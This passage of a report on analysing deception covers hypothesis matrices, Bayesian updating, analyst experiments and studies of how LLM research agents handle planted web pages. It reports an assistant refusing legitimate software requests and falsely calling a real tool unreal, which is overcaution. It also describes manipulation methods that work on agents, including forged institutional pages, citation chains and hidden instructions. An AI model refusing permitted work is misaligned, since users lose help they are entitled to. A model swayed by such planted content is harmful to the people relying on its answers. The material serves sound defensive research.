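- A program uses these estimates to find the evidence that would most change the conclusion. This may be something a deceiver has to hide, or something that should be visible but is missing.

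The method also separates local from global deception. An informant who invents a story for money affects one line of reporting, while a state hiding a fleet has to affect many. Because a single false report may look the same in both cases, analysts look for a consistent pattern across different events, dates and kinds of source.

Stech and Elsässer illustrated ACH-CD with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to invade Midway Island and destroy the American aircraft carriers that came to retake it. American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan, and false radio traffic suggested that the carriers were still in the south-west Pacific. The carriers were actually waiting near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers. Stech and Elsässer gave an ambush a prior probability of 9 percent, then added the evidence available to the Japanese navy at the time. The probability rose to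 70 percent in May and 98 percent by 3 June.

The result is weak evidence for the method, because the authors chose the probabilities knowing how the battle had ended. But their tally for ordinary ACH shows a problem with counting inconsistencies. Six items counted against the hypothesis that the Americans would be surprised and not respond, seven against an ambush, and nine against the response that Japan expected. An analyst who followed Heuer's rule mechanically would have concluded that the American carriers would stay away.

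### A certificate missing from the register

Suppose an agent reads on a trade site that Maker C's heat pump has a certificate for use in extreme cold. The institute that issues these certificates keeps a public register, and the agent cannot find the pump there. It considers three hypotheses:

- *True:* the pump has the certificate.
- *Honest error:* the pump has no certificate, and whoever says otherwise is mistaken.
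- *Planted:* the pump has no certificate, and somebody is spreading the claim to deceive buyers.

A complete matrix would also need a column for "other", which could include a seller who plants pages about a pump that really does have a certificate. With only three columns, the matrix might look like this:

| | True | Honest error | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
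| Probability of a favourable page | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability of no register entry | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Inconsistencies, counting anything below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the three probabilities | 0.0300 | 0.0560 | 0.0405 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The missing entry counts against "true", because the institute usually lists the certificates it issues. The favourable page counts against "honest error", because few people would make that mistake. Nothing counts against "planted", so it is the best-supported hypothesis under Heuer's rule of preferring the one with the least evidence against it.

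Bayes' rule gives a different ranking. For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of each item under that hypothesis, assuming the two items are independent given the hypothesis. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.1265. The evidence makes "planted" more than six times as probable as before, but "honest error" is still more probable because its prior was 0.35.

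The agent can already advise a buyer not to rely on the claim that the pump is certified, because there is a 76 percent probability that it has no certificate. This advice holds whether the claim is a mistake or a fraud. Which one it is matters more for the site's other pages, which the agent should trust much less if somebody planted this one.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) loses information even without a deception hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example using a version of ACH that scores each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, and hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method adds up only the negative scores, so it ranks B (−1) above A (−2), although four of the five items strongly support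 A.

They suggest that the rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can disprove theories but never prove them. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a missing register entry does not disprove the claim that one pump has a certificate, because the institute may be slow to update its register. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, criticizes Heuer and Pherson more broadly for blaming failures on emotion and psychological bias and neglecting errors of logic.

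### Why a deception hypothesis needs a prior and risky predictions

Deception can explain a favourable page, an unfavourable page or no page at all. If analysts only count inconsistencies, they will never find any with a flexible enough deception hypothesis, so it can rank first every time. Giving it a prior limits this advantage. The next table varies the prior for "planted" and keeps the ratio between the other two priors fixed.

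| Prior of "planted" | Inconsistencies with "planted" | Probability of "planted" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |

"Planted" becomes more probable than "honest error" when its prior exceeds about 7 percent. The agent may not know whether 5 or 10 percent is more realistic for such claims, so it should tell the reader that the answer depends on this estimate. Counting inconsistencies would not reveal this dependence, because the count is zero in every row.

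A prior is not enough if the agent can adjust the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, as the CIA officers who suspected Yuri Nosenko did. Probabilities prevent this, because the probabilities of all possible results under one hypothesis must add up to 1. If a missing register entry has a probability of 0.9 under "planted", an existing entry can have only 0.1. If the agent then finds the entry, the probability of "planted" falls from 0.05 to about 0.02, and that of "true" rises to 0.94.

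Someone could avoid that risk by arguing that planters are equally likely to choose pumps with and without entries. Each result would then have a probability of 0.5 under "planted". But if the entry were missing, the probability of "planted" would rise to only 0.21 instead of 0.32. A hypothesis that predicts a result more confidently gains more probability if the result occurs and loses more if it doesn't.

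The agent should therefore assign a probability to each prediction it writes down before searching. It should also look for evidence that could distinguish deception from error, since either would lead to a missing entry. Suppose it finds that the certificate number on the trade site belongs to a similar pump from the same maker. If the probability of finding this is 0.5 under "honest error" and 0.05 under each other hypothesis, the probability of "honest error" rises from 0.44 to 0.89.

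In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) examined Bayesian networks, which apply Bayes' rule to many linked items, and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He found that performance improved when negative evidence, such as a missing register entry, was included along with positive observations.

### Experiments on people

Most early research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, used abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues set out to test ACH on a task closer to real analysis in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). The same team published a journal article with that title in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

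Lehner's team divided 24 people among four conditions and gave them evidence in stages, with later items supporting a hypothesis that the early ones had contradicted. ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, who had shown less of it to begin with. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel's *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), ACH did not appear to make people more willing to change their minds. The groups were too small for either result to be strong evidence.

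Whitesmith (2019) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. She notes that many published studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, but argues that a small sample alone does not make a study too weak to detect an effect.

The most detailed experiment took place at a British intelligence organisation. Fifty analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day's training in ACH and had to use it on the task. The other half could use any approach.

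Bayes' rule gave the Conda tribe the highest probability, 46 percent. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the analysts gave, while Dhami and colleagues studied their written work.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 1 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
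| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. The differences in accuracy and the sums could be due to chance, but those in the last two rows probably are not. ACH helped analysts recognise diagnostic evidence, as Heuer intended, but did not help them reach better conclusions. Analysts who used it were also much less likely to consider the priors.

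Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method exactly. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 combined evidence for and against. For 9 of the 25, the final conclusion did not match their own revised matrix. Heuer had told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to add whatever they had left out. In the other group, all 16 conclusions that the researchers could check matched the analysts' earlier working.

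### What defenders can reply

Defenders of ACH could reasonably object that half a day's training is too little, and that the experiment mostly tested people who were not following the method. Five people are too few to show how well the strict rule works. But training may not solve the problem. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. A British defence manual even changes the rule, so that analysts score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. An ordinary program could apply Heuer's rule perfectly, but it would still choose "planted" in the certificate example.

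The task also gave participants a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages, which real analysts rarely receive. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should be easier to apply to a tidy problem than a messy one, so failure on the simple task is a bad sign. That seems right for the matrix itself but less convincing for the earlier steps, because one of ACH's main purposes is to list possibilities that analysts might otherwise miss, and the researchers supplied all four hypotheses.

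Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic evidence. They gave six criminal cases to 227 Canadians with university degrees. The evidence used words such as "likely" instead of percentages, and two informants in each case had Admiralty code grades. The researchers first asked participants what probability they attached to each word and grade, then checked whether their conclusions agreed with those figures. ACH gave no advantage. Its users also tended to treat a 50 percent chance that a claim was true as support for the claim, although it supported neither side. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users often counted two perfectly correlated items as independent evidence.

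None of these experiments shows how ACH performs against planted evidence. In the tribe task, the researchers told analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum so that they would not worry about deception. ACH might help by prompting analysts to consider deception at all, so a fair test would need to include false documents and leave participants to think of deception themselves.

Heuer also valued the matrix as a record. Two analysts who disagree can find the cell where their judgements differ and discuss it. This could be useful even if the matrix improved neither analyst's first answer.

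### What improved accuracy

Mandel and colleagues got better results by correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. If an analyst assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four mutually exclusive possibilities, the total is 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 1. This kind of correction reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 0.09. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

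Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, which means much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme guesses. But averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging random answers did not. The analysts therefore had some real knowledge that individual errors had obscured.

Training in probability also helped. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11 percent in tournaments over four years. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study of intelligence analysts who gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the one they had rated more probable, but 83 percent did after brief training in Bayes' rule.

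A developer could average several assessments from an agent, preferably using different models. This would reduce random errors but not shared ones. If every run relied on the same planted page, the average would be wrong too.

### Tests of language models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of structured techniques on current kinds of models. It tested 15 models on 988 cases drawn from research papers, accident investigations, computer failures and company finances, with the conclusions removed. The models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In one version they answered directly, and in the other they could choose from 12 techniques used in intelligence analysis, including ACH, and apply several in sequence.

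Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. Human experts who judged 1,500 comparisons ranked the models in almost the same order. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was close to zero.

The effect varied by subject, which the average doesn't show. In finance, computer failures and accident investigations, 11 of the 15 models improved, and the average gain was about 25 points. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, 12 got worse, and the average loss was about 25 points. The scientific cases required one main hypothesis, while the others allowed as many as the evidence supported. Techniques for generating alternative hypotheses may help more when the answer can include more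 than one.

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and found several cases in which a model using the techniques identified many plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final answer.

The experiment did not measure the effect of ACH separately, and it scored the quality of hypotheses, not whether a model reached the right conclusion. An older study, *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024), gave models such as GPT-4 a different structure, a tree linking reports to possible plots. The tree helped to separate relevant reports from irrelevant ones on three intelligence training exercises, but the explanations stayed superficial.

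No published test appears to compare an ACH matrix with plain prompting on planted evidence, or to check whether the matrix determines a model's answer. A program could ensure that the matrix determines the answer by calculating the final probabilities from its cells. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) points out that ACH leaves the analyst to judge when to commit to an answer. The program could instead apply a rule, such as reporting a question as unresolved unless one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8. Under that rule, the certificate question would remain unresolved, with "honest error" leading at 0.44.

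But a model biased towards one answer could still fill in the cells to support it. For example, it might assume that the institute often forgets to list certificates, and change the probability of a missing entry under "true" from 0.1 to 0.4. That raises the probability of "true" from 0.24 to 0.55, and the arithmetic is still correct. The agent can check this cell by taking 20 pumps whose certificates it has confirmed elsewhere and looking them up in the register. If 2 are missing, 0.1 is a reasonable estimate, and if 8 are missing, 0.4 is.

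## How research agents behave when they meet planted pages

Most agents work without a matrix or a grading scheme, and several teams have tested how such agents respond to planted pages, with widely varying results. A single false document misled the agents in more than half of the reports that Zhu and colleagues collected. By contrast, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, manipulated search results in six ways, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what they were promoting. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the agent could find, or already knew, anything else about the subject.

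### One false document in a long research task

Zhu and colleagues took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that call for long reports. For each task, their system, MisKnow-Agent, invented a false conclusion with precise figures. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. For this task, MisKnow-Agent made up a new setting in the chemistry program Gaussian and claimed that it solves the problem, that it improves accuracy by at least 17.3 percent and that 92 percent of research groups already favor it.

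MisKnow-Agent then wrote up each conclusion as a research paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post. It attributed versions in each format to five invented institutions at each of three levels of authority. This produced 60 documents per task (4 formats × 3 levels × 5 institutions), or 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the researchers' checks.

Two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each carried out the tasks with three different models. The researchers put the false documents into the collection that the agents searched, alongside ordinary web results, and published nothing on the web. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely quoted or refuted it.

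| False documents available | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The agents never reached the false conclusions without the planted document, so the document caused the entire rise to 54.7 percent. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly.

The models that drove the agents had already classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked, so they were able to recognize the deception. MisKnow-Agent had rewritten any document that one of its five checking models accepted, so this result doesn't show that the models detect all false documents. A model asked whether a document is misleading looks for reasons to doubt it, while an agent researching how to model an electric field looks for an answer, which the document appears to provide.

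### Authority, style and timing

In the next table, the authority rows all use paper-style documents, and the style rows all use high-authority institutions. The agents had access to up to three false documents. The last column shows results for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

| Apparent source | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
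| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The authority levels differed only in the publisher's name and web address, because MisKnow-Agent had instructions to write equally well for all of them. The double agent Garbo spent years earning the trust that these documents got from an institution's name. The effect of style is harder to interpret because a paper has room for methods and measurements that a short post leaves out. The agents may have responded partly to the amount of apparent evidence.

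Gemini's product offers no way to alter its search results, so the researchers supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. An agent could reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it found itself, so Gemini's figures may overstate the effect of planted web pages. Gemini also responded more to repetition than the open-source agents did. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three.

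The timing of a false document mattered more than its apparent source. Agents adopted the false documents' conclusion 40.5 percent of the time when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2 percent when they could appear only in later searches, and 85.5 percent when they came at the end of the last search results, just before the agent wrote its report. The middle figure is not quite comparable, because the documents appeared only if they suited one of the agent's later searches, and some agents may never have seen them. But agents in the first condition received the documents immediately and were still misled less than half as often as those in the last. An agent that reads a false document early has time to find something that contradicts or displaces it.

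WebThinker's results suggest that crowding out is at least part of the explanation. WebThinker divides a question into smaller ones, compresses what it reads and writes its report section by section. When the planted documents appeared in the first search results, it adopted the false conclusion 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for DeerFlow, which passes on its documents mostly intact. When the planted documents arrived late, WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow (87.7 percent compared with 83.3 percent). It had apparently been losing the early documents along the way instead of judging them, so it presumably loses true documents too.

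Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting the adoption rate into two factors:

adoption rate = share of runs that retrieve a false document × share of those runs that adopt its conclusion

| Agent and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted it after retrieval | Adopted it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
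| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |

WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro has the second-lowest overall rate, but only because it found the planted documents less often. When it did find one, it was more likely to be misled than any other combination except DeerFlow with the same model.

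The experiment almost guaranteed that the agent would find the document, so 54.7 percent is not the chance that a planted web page will succeed. By the same formula, if only 5 percent of runs retrieved a page and 65 percent of those adopted its claim, the page would mislead about 3 percent of reports.

### Recommendations from manipulated search results

Chen and colleagues built SearchGEO, a test with 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each, an imaginary attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular brand. Thirteen models answered every request seven times, once with clean search results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation, for 308 answers per model. The manipulated entries replaced the first result, or the first three, in a list of ten. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's brand.

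| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements in a page | 2.4% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| A search extract that does not match its page | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| One page that seems to come from an institution | 14.2% | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| Three separate-looking pages that agree | 24.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
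| Three pages linked by citations | 37.2% | 31.8% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, at zero, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest. All 13 models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

Hidden instructions succeeded in 2 of 572 attempts, while the citation chains succeeded in 213. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are especially informative because the instructions and the false statements were hidden in exactly the same places. Gemini almost never recommended the brand when hidden text told it to, but it was eight times as likely to recommend it when the hidden text gave false evidence in the brand's favour.

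In the citation chains, a review cited an institution's page and a forum post cited both, so the links showed that the three pages were not independent. An analyst following the rules for corroboration would have counted them as one source, but they persuaded most of the models more than three pages without visible links did.

The researchers also varied the number of manipulated results shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The manipulation succeeded 39 percent of the time with one page, 55 percent with two separate-looking pages and 77 percent with three. Showing the same institution's page two or three times made hardly any difference. Exact copies did sway models strongly in the earlier experiments, but those models had to choose between two answers about invented people or events. An agent asked for a product has many other options, and may recognise that one page has turned up twice.

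Success rates don't count attacks that shifted the answer without producing a recommendation. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had shifted towards the attacker's claim. When a citation chain failed to produce a recommendation, 15 percent of the answers had still shifted by at least 0.3 from the answer to the same question with clean results.

The models that did best resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged some pages as possibly part of a coordinated campaign and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on its training data. Relying on training data works for established products but gives no protection when the data doesn't cover the subject.

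### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro. It adopted 60 to 65 percent of the false conclusions in MisKnow-Agent, depending on which agent used it, but recommended the attacker's brand in only 9.1 percent of SearchGEO's attacks. The choice of models therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the studies.

Some of the gap between the SearchGEO and MisKnow-Agent results comes from averaging. SearchGEO's overall figure includes three kinds of manipulation that rarely work on any model. The other three are closer to what MisKnow-Agent did, and their average success rate is about 25 percent across all the models, 17 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 55 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. So a sizeable gap remains for DeepSeek but not for Gemini.

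SearchGEO put its manipulated pages at the top of the search results, which should have made them more effective, but both studies found that position hardly mattered. The results of later searches may have mattered more. If a SearchGEO agent tried a different query, it got clean results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made almost five searches per question, more than the other two models whose searches the researchers compared, so it had several chances to find honest pages. In MisKnow-Agent, a false document could appear in any search it matched.

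The biggest difference is probably in the questions. Someone who asks for an accounting service can get honest recommendations from many websites, and the model already knows the main brands, so the attacker's brand has to displace them. But nobody publishes a page to say that Gaussian has no such setting. An agent that looks for disagreement will find none, and it has to recognise that the lack of any other mention of the setting is evidence. It could check the program's manual and notice that the setting is missing, much as Heuer advised analysts to ask what traces a real plan would leave.

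An earlier test, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), also gave search agents unreliable results, and Zhu and colleagues followed its practice of inserting documents instead of publishing them. *SafeSearch* cannot explain why the two later studies differ. According to Chen and colleagues, it covers a broader range of risks and does not analyse which mechanisms make an agent endorse a claim.

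*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gives more direct evidence that prior knowledge matters. The study replaced the search tools of 12 systems with a program that wrote one document for every search and could be set to make it false, irrelevant or untrustworthy in appearance. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and the models could answer many of its questions without searching. Accuracy fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions the models could rarely answer from memory, so a model that appears to recognize false pages may just be remembering the answer.

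The systems also rejected false documents less reliably than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research model, gave wrong answers 34 percent of the time when every document was irrelevant and 59 percent when every document was relevant but false.

Warning signs about the source had little effect on the smaller models. Rousseau and colleagues attributed true documents to websites on a list of fake and misleading news outlets, and wrote them in a matching style. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered 78 to 80 percent of questions correctly whether all, half or none of its documents looked like this. Using the documents gave the right answers because they were true, but the result suggests that the model did not take their source into account. GPT-5-mini at high effort responded to the dubious sources by searching for better ones, and used up its limit of 100 searches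 in 63 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent when the sources looked respectable.

### Invented topics on the live web

Laboratory tests assume that the agent finds the planted page. Two field studies published real pages to learn how often that happens.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, made up 56 harmless claims, for example that small aircraft at an air show in Singapore are always red. They published one page about each claim and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared, and leaving them out raises the figure to 42 percent.

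Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page warned the reader about it. The researchers asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The tone affected how often answers warned about a page more than how often they cited or used it.

| Tone of the question | Answers in which the page appeared | Warnings, among answers that cited or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
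| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

The differences in the middle column could be due to chance. Agents are more likely to tell sceptical users than other users that the page is doubtful, but they are about as likely to give the page to either group.

All the questions mentioned the invented claim, on the assumption that the user had already heard it. A person who asked generally about air shows would probably never see the page. But a research agent could find it even if its user never mentioned the claim, by reading about the claim on one site and searching for more.

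In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten Chinese and English AI search services in spring 2026. They posted articles about a made-up concept on public websites that the services often cited. Eight of the ten services cited an article within seven days. The researchers also wrote about an invented product and argued for a distinctive opinion on an established subject. The next table covers the answers each service gave from the day it first cited an article.

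| Subject | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated its distinctive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These figures do not measure belief, because an answer can cite an article in order to question it, and Liu and colleagues did not record whether the answers endorsed the claims. A planted page can fail even when it has no competition. Nobody else had written about the invented product, but its distinctive claims seldom reached the answers. The study does not isolate the effect of competition, because the three subjects led to different kinds of question.

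The researchers deleted their articles after eleven days, but some services were still citing them when the study ended four days later. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another invented subject. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. The attempt was cheap, but a single purchase can't establish how often paid promotion like this succeeds.

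### False claims that others have already checked

Chatbots did much better against state propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

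On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did. A search engine counted as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links.

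NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, so the chatbots probably had accurate pages to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The two field studies used invented topics, which are an extreme case of that scarcity. The propaganda test therefore supports only the conclusion that chatbots can often correct a falsehood once somebody else has done so.

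Results also depend on the chatbot. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time. Most of the difference arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so the 53 percent does not measure how often they repeated propaganda.

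When NPR tested ChatGPT with a question about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, the answer noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A grading scheme would require this kind of attention to where a number originated. Microsoft's Copilot, answering a similar question for NewsGuard, cited a fake news site reportedly controlled by the Chinese government and repeated the false figure.

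A warning can also come too late in an answer to help. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful debunking, but a study that records only whether an answer contains a warning would have.

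### Instructions to verify and second reviewers

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was a paragraph added to the user's question, instructing the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it, and to qualify or leave out any claim with weak evidence. The second was a separate agent, using the same model, that reviewed the finished report. It searched for evidence on each important claim, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

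| Defence | Adoption of the false conclusion, range for three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% | 57% |
| Reviewer | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Each defence helped every model. Combining them brought one model down to 15 percent, but left Intern-S1-Pro worse off than either did alone. The researchers suspect that the reviewer was finding the false documents again, because it searched the same collection as the original agent. If a report says that Gaussian has a new setting, a reviewer that searches for that setting will find the document the claim came from and may accept it as support. The reviewer would do better to exclude that document and anything derived from it, which is possible only if the agent recorded each claim's source.

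The reviewer could also have checked real web pages, which were still available to it and which the planter could not have written. The agents were told to use primary sources, but evidently they did not always do so.

SearchGEO's defence prompt drew on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. The prompt told the agent to scrutinise sources, compare them and look for signs of injected instructions. Chen and colleagues also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with its own standard instructions and tools.

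| Model | Attack success with no defence | With the defence prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt cut successful attacks by almost two thirds on MiniMax-M2.7 but by only about a fifth on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. OpenClaw made attacks less successful against two models and slightly more successful against Gemini. For attacks that used a single forged institution, it raised Gemini's rate by 32 percentage points. The researchers did not find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A developer therefore has to test a defence on the combination of model and software that users will get.

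Asking a model to assess its own answer is a weak check, because the model may overrate the answer most when it is wrong. On questions about consumer technology, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of the answers they had given after successful attacks. The models gave these answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-5.4-mini, which rated the same answers without knowing about the attacks, gave them 0.30. On answers that had resisted an attack, the two ratings were only 0.05 apart.

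### Rejecting genuine software

An agent can score zero on attack success by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem with ten requests for add-ons to the assistant OpenClaw, which let it perform tasks such as booking flights. A bad recommendation would be especially harmful because the user might install whatever the agent named. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests. In eight of them, it said that OpenClaw, or a way of adding such a feature to it, wasn't real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly.

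The researchers then added three planted pages that agreed on an invented add-on. Claude refused all ten requests again. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on every time and gave the command to install it. In a wider test of 18 requests involving OpenClaw and two other systems, Claude accepted none of the invented add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Claude refused every request about OpenClaw, whether the search results were clean or planted. Its refusals protected users from the invented add-ons but gave no information about whether the results were planted, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1. GPT-5.4-mini recommended something in every case, so its recommendations were equally uninformative. Which behaviour does more harm depends on how many requests involve planted pages. If 1 in 100 does, as in the earlier example of false alarms, an agent like Claude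 would turn away 99 users with clean results for each one it protected.

Claude did not reject new software indiscriminately. It made no false rejections in three clean tests with Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant, or in eight with ordinary developer tools. It also stopped denying that OpenClaw was genuine when the researchers changed four of the requests to harmless ones, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. However, it still gave no useful answer to three of the four. The stakes evidently influenced its caution, as they should, but it could have helped these users more by checking the software's official site and telling them what it found.

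## Whether an agent's grades control its conclusions

A source grade can affect an agent's report only if the agent reads a claim's provenance, turns what it finds into a grade, and lets the grade limit how firmly it states the claim. Suppose a dealer's blog, a trade site and a buyers' guide all give a 2 percent failure rate for Maker B's heat pumps. The agent might not notice that the other two sites copied the dealer. It might notice and still grade the figure 2, "probably true". Or it might grade the figure 6, because it has nothing independent to compare it with, and then write that Maker B's pumps have a 2 percent failure rate. The reader sees the same sentence in all three cases, so finding the fault requires testing each step separately.

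### A hunch that four pages repeat

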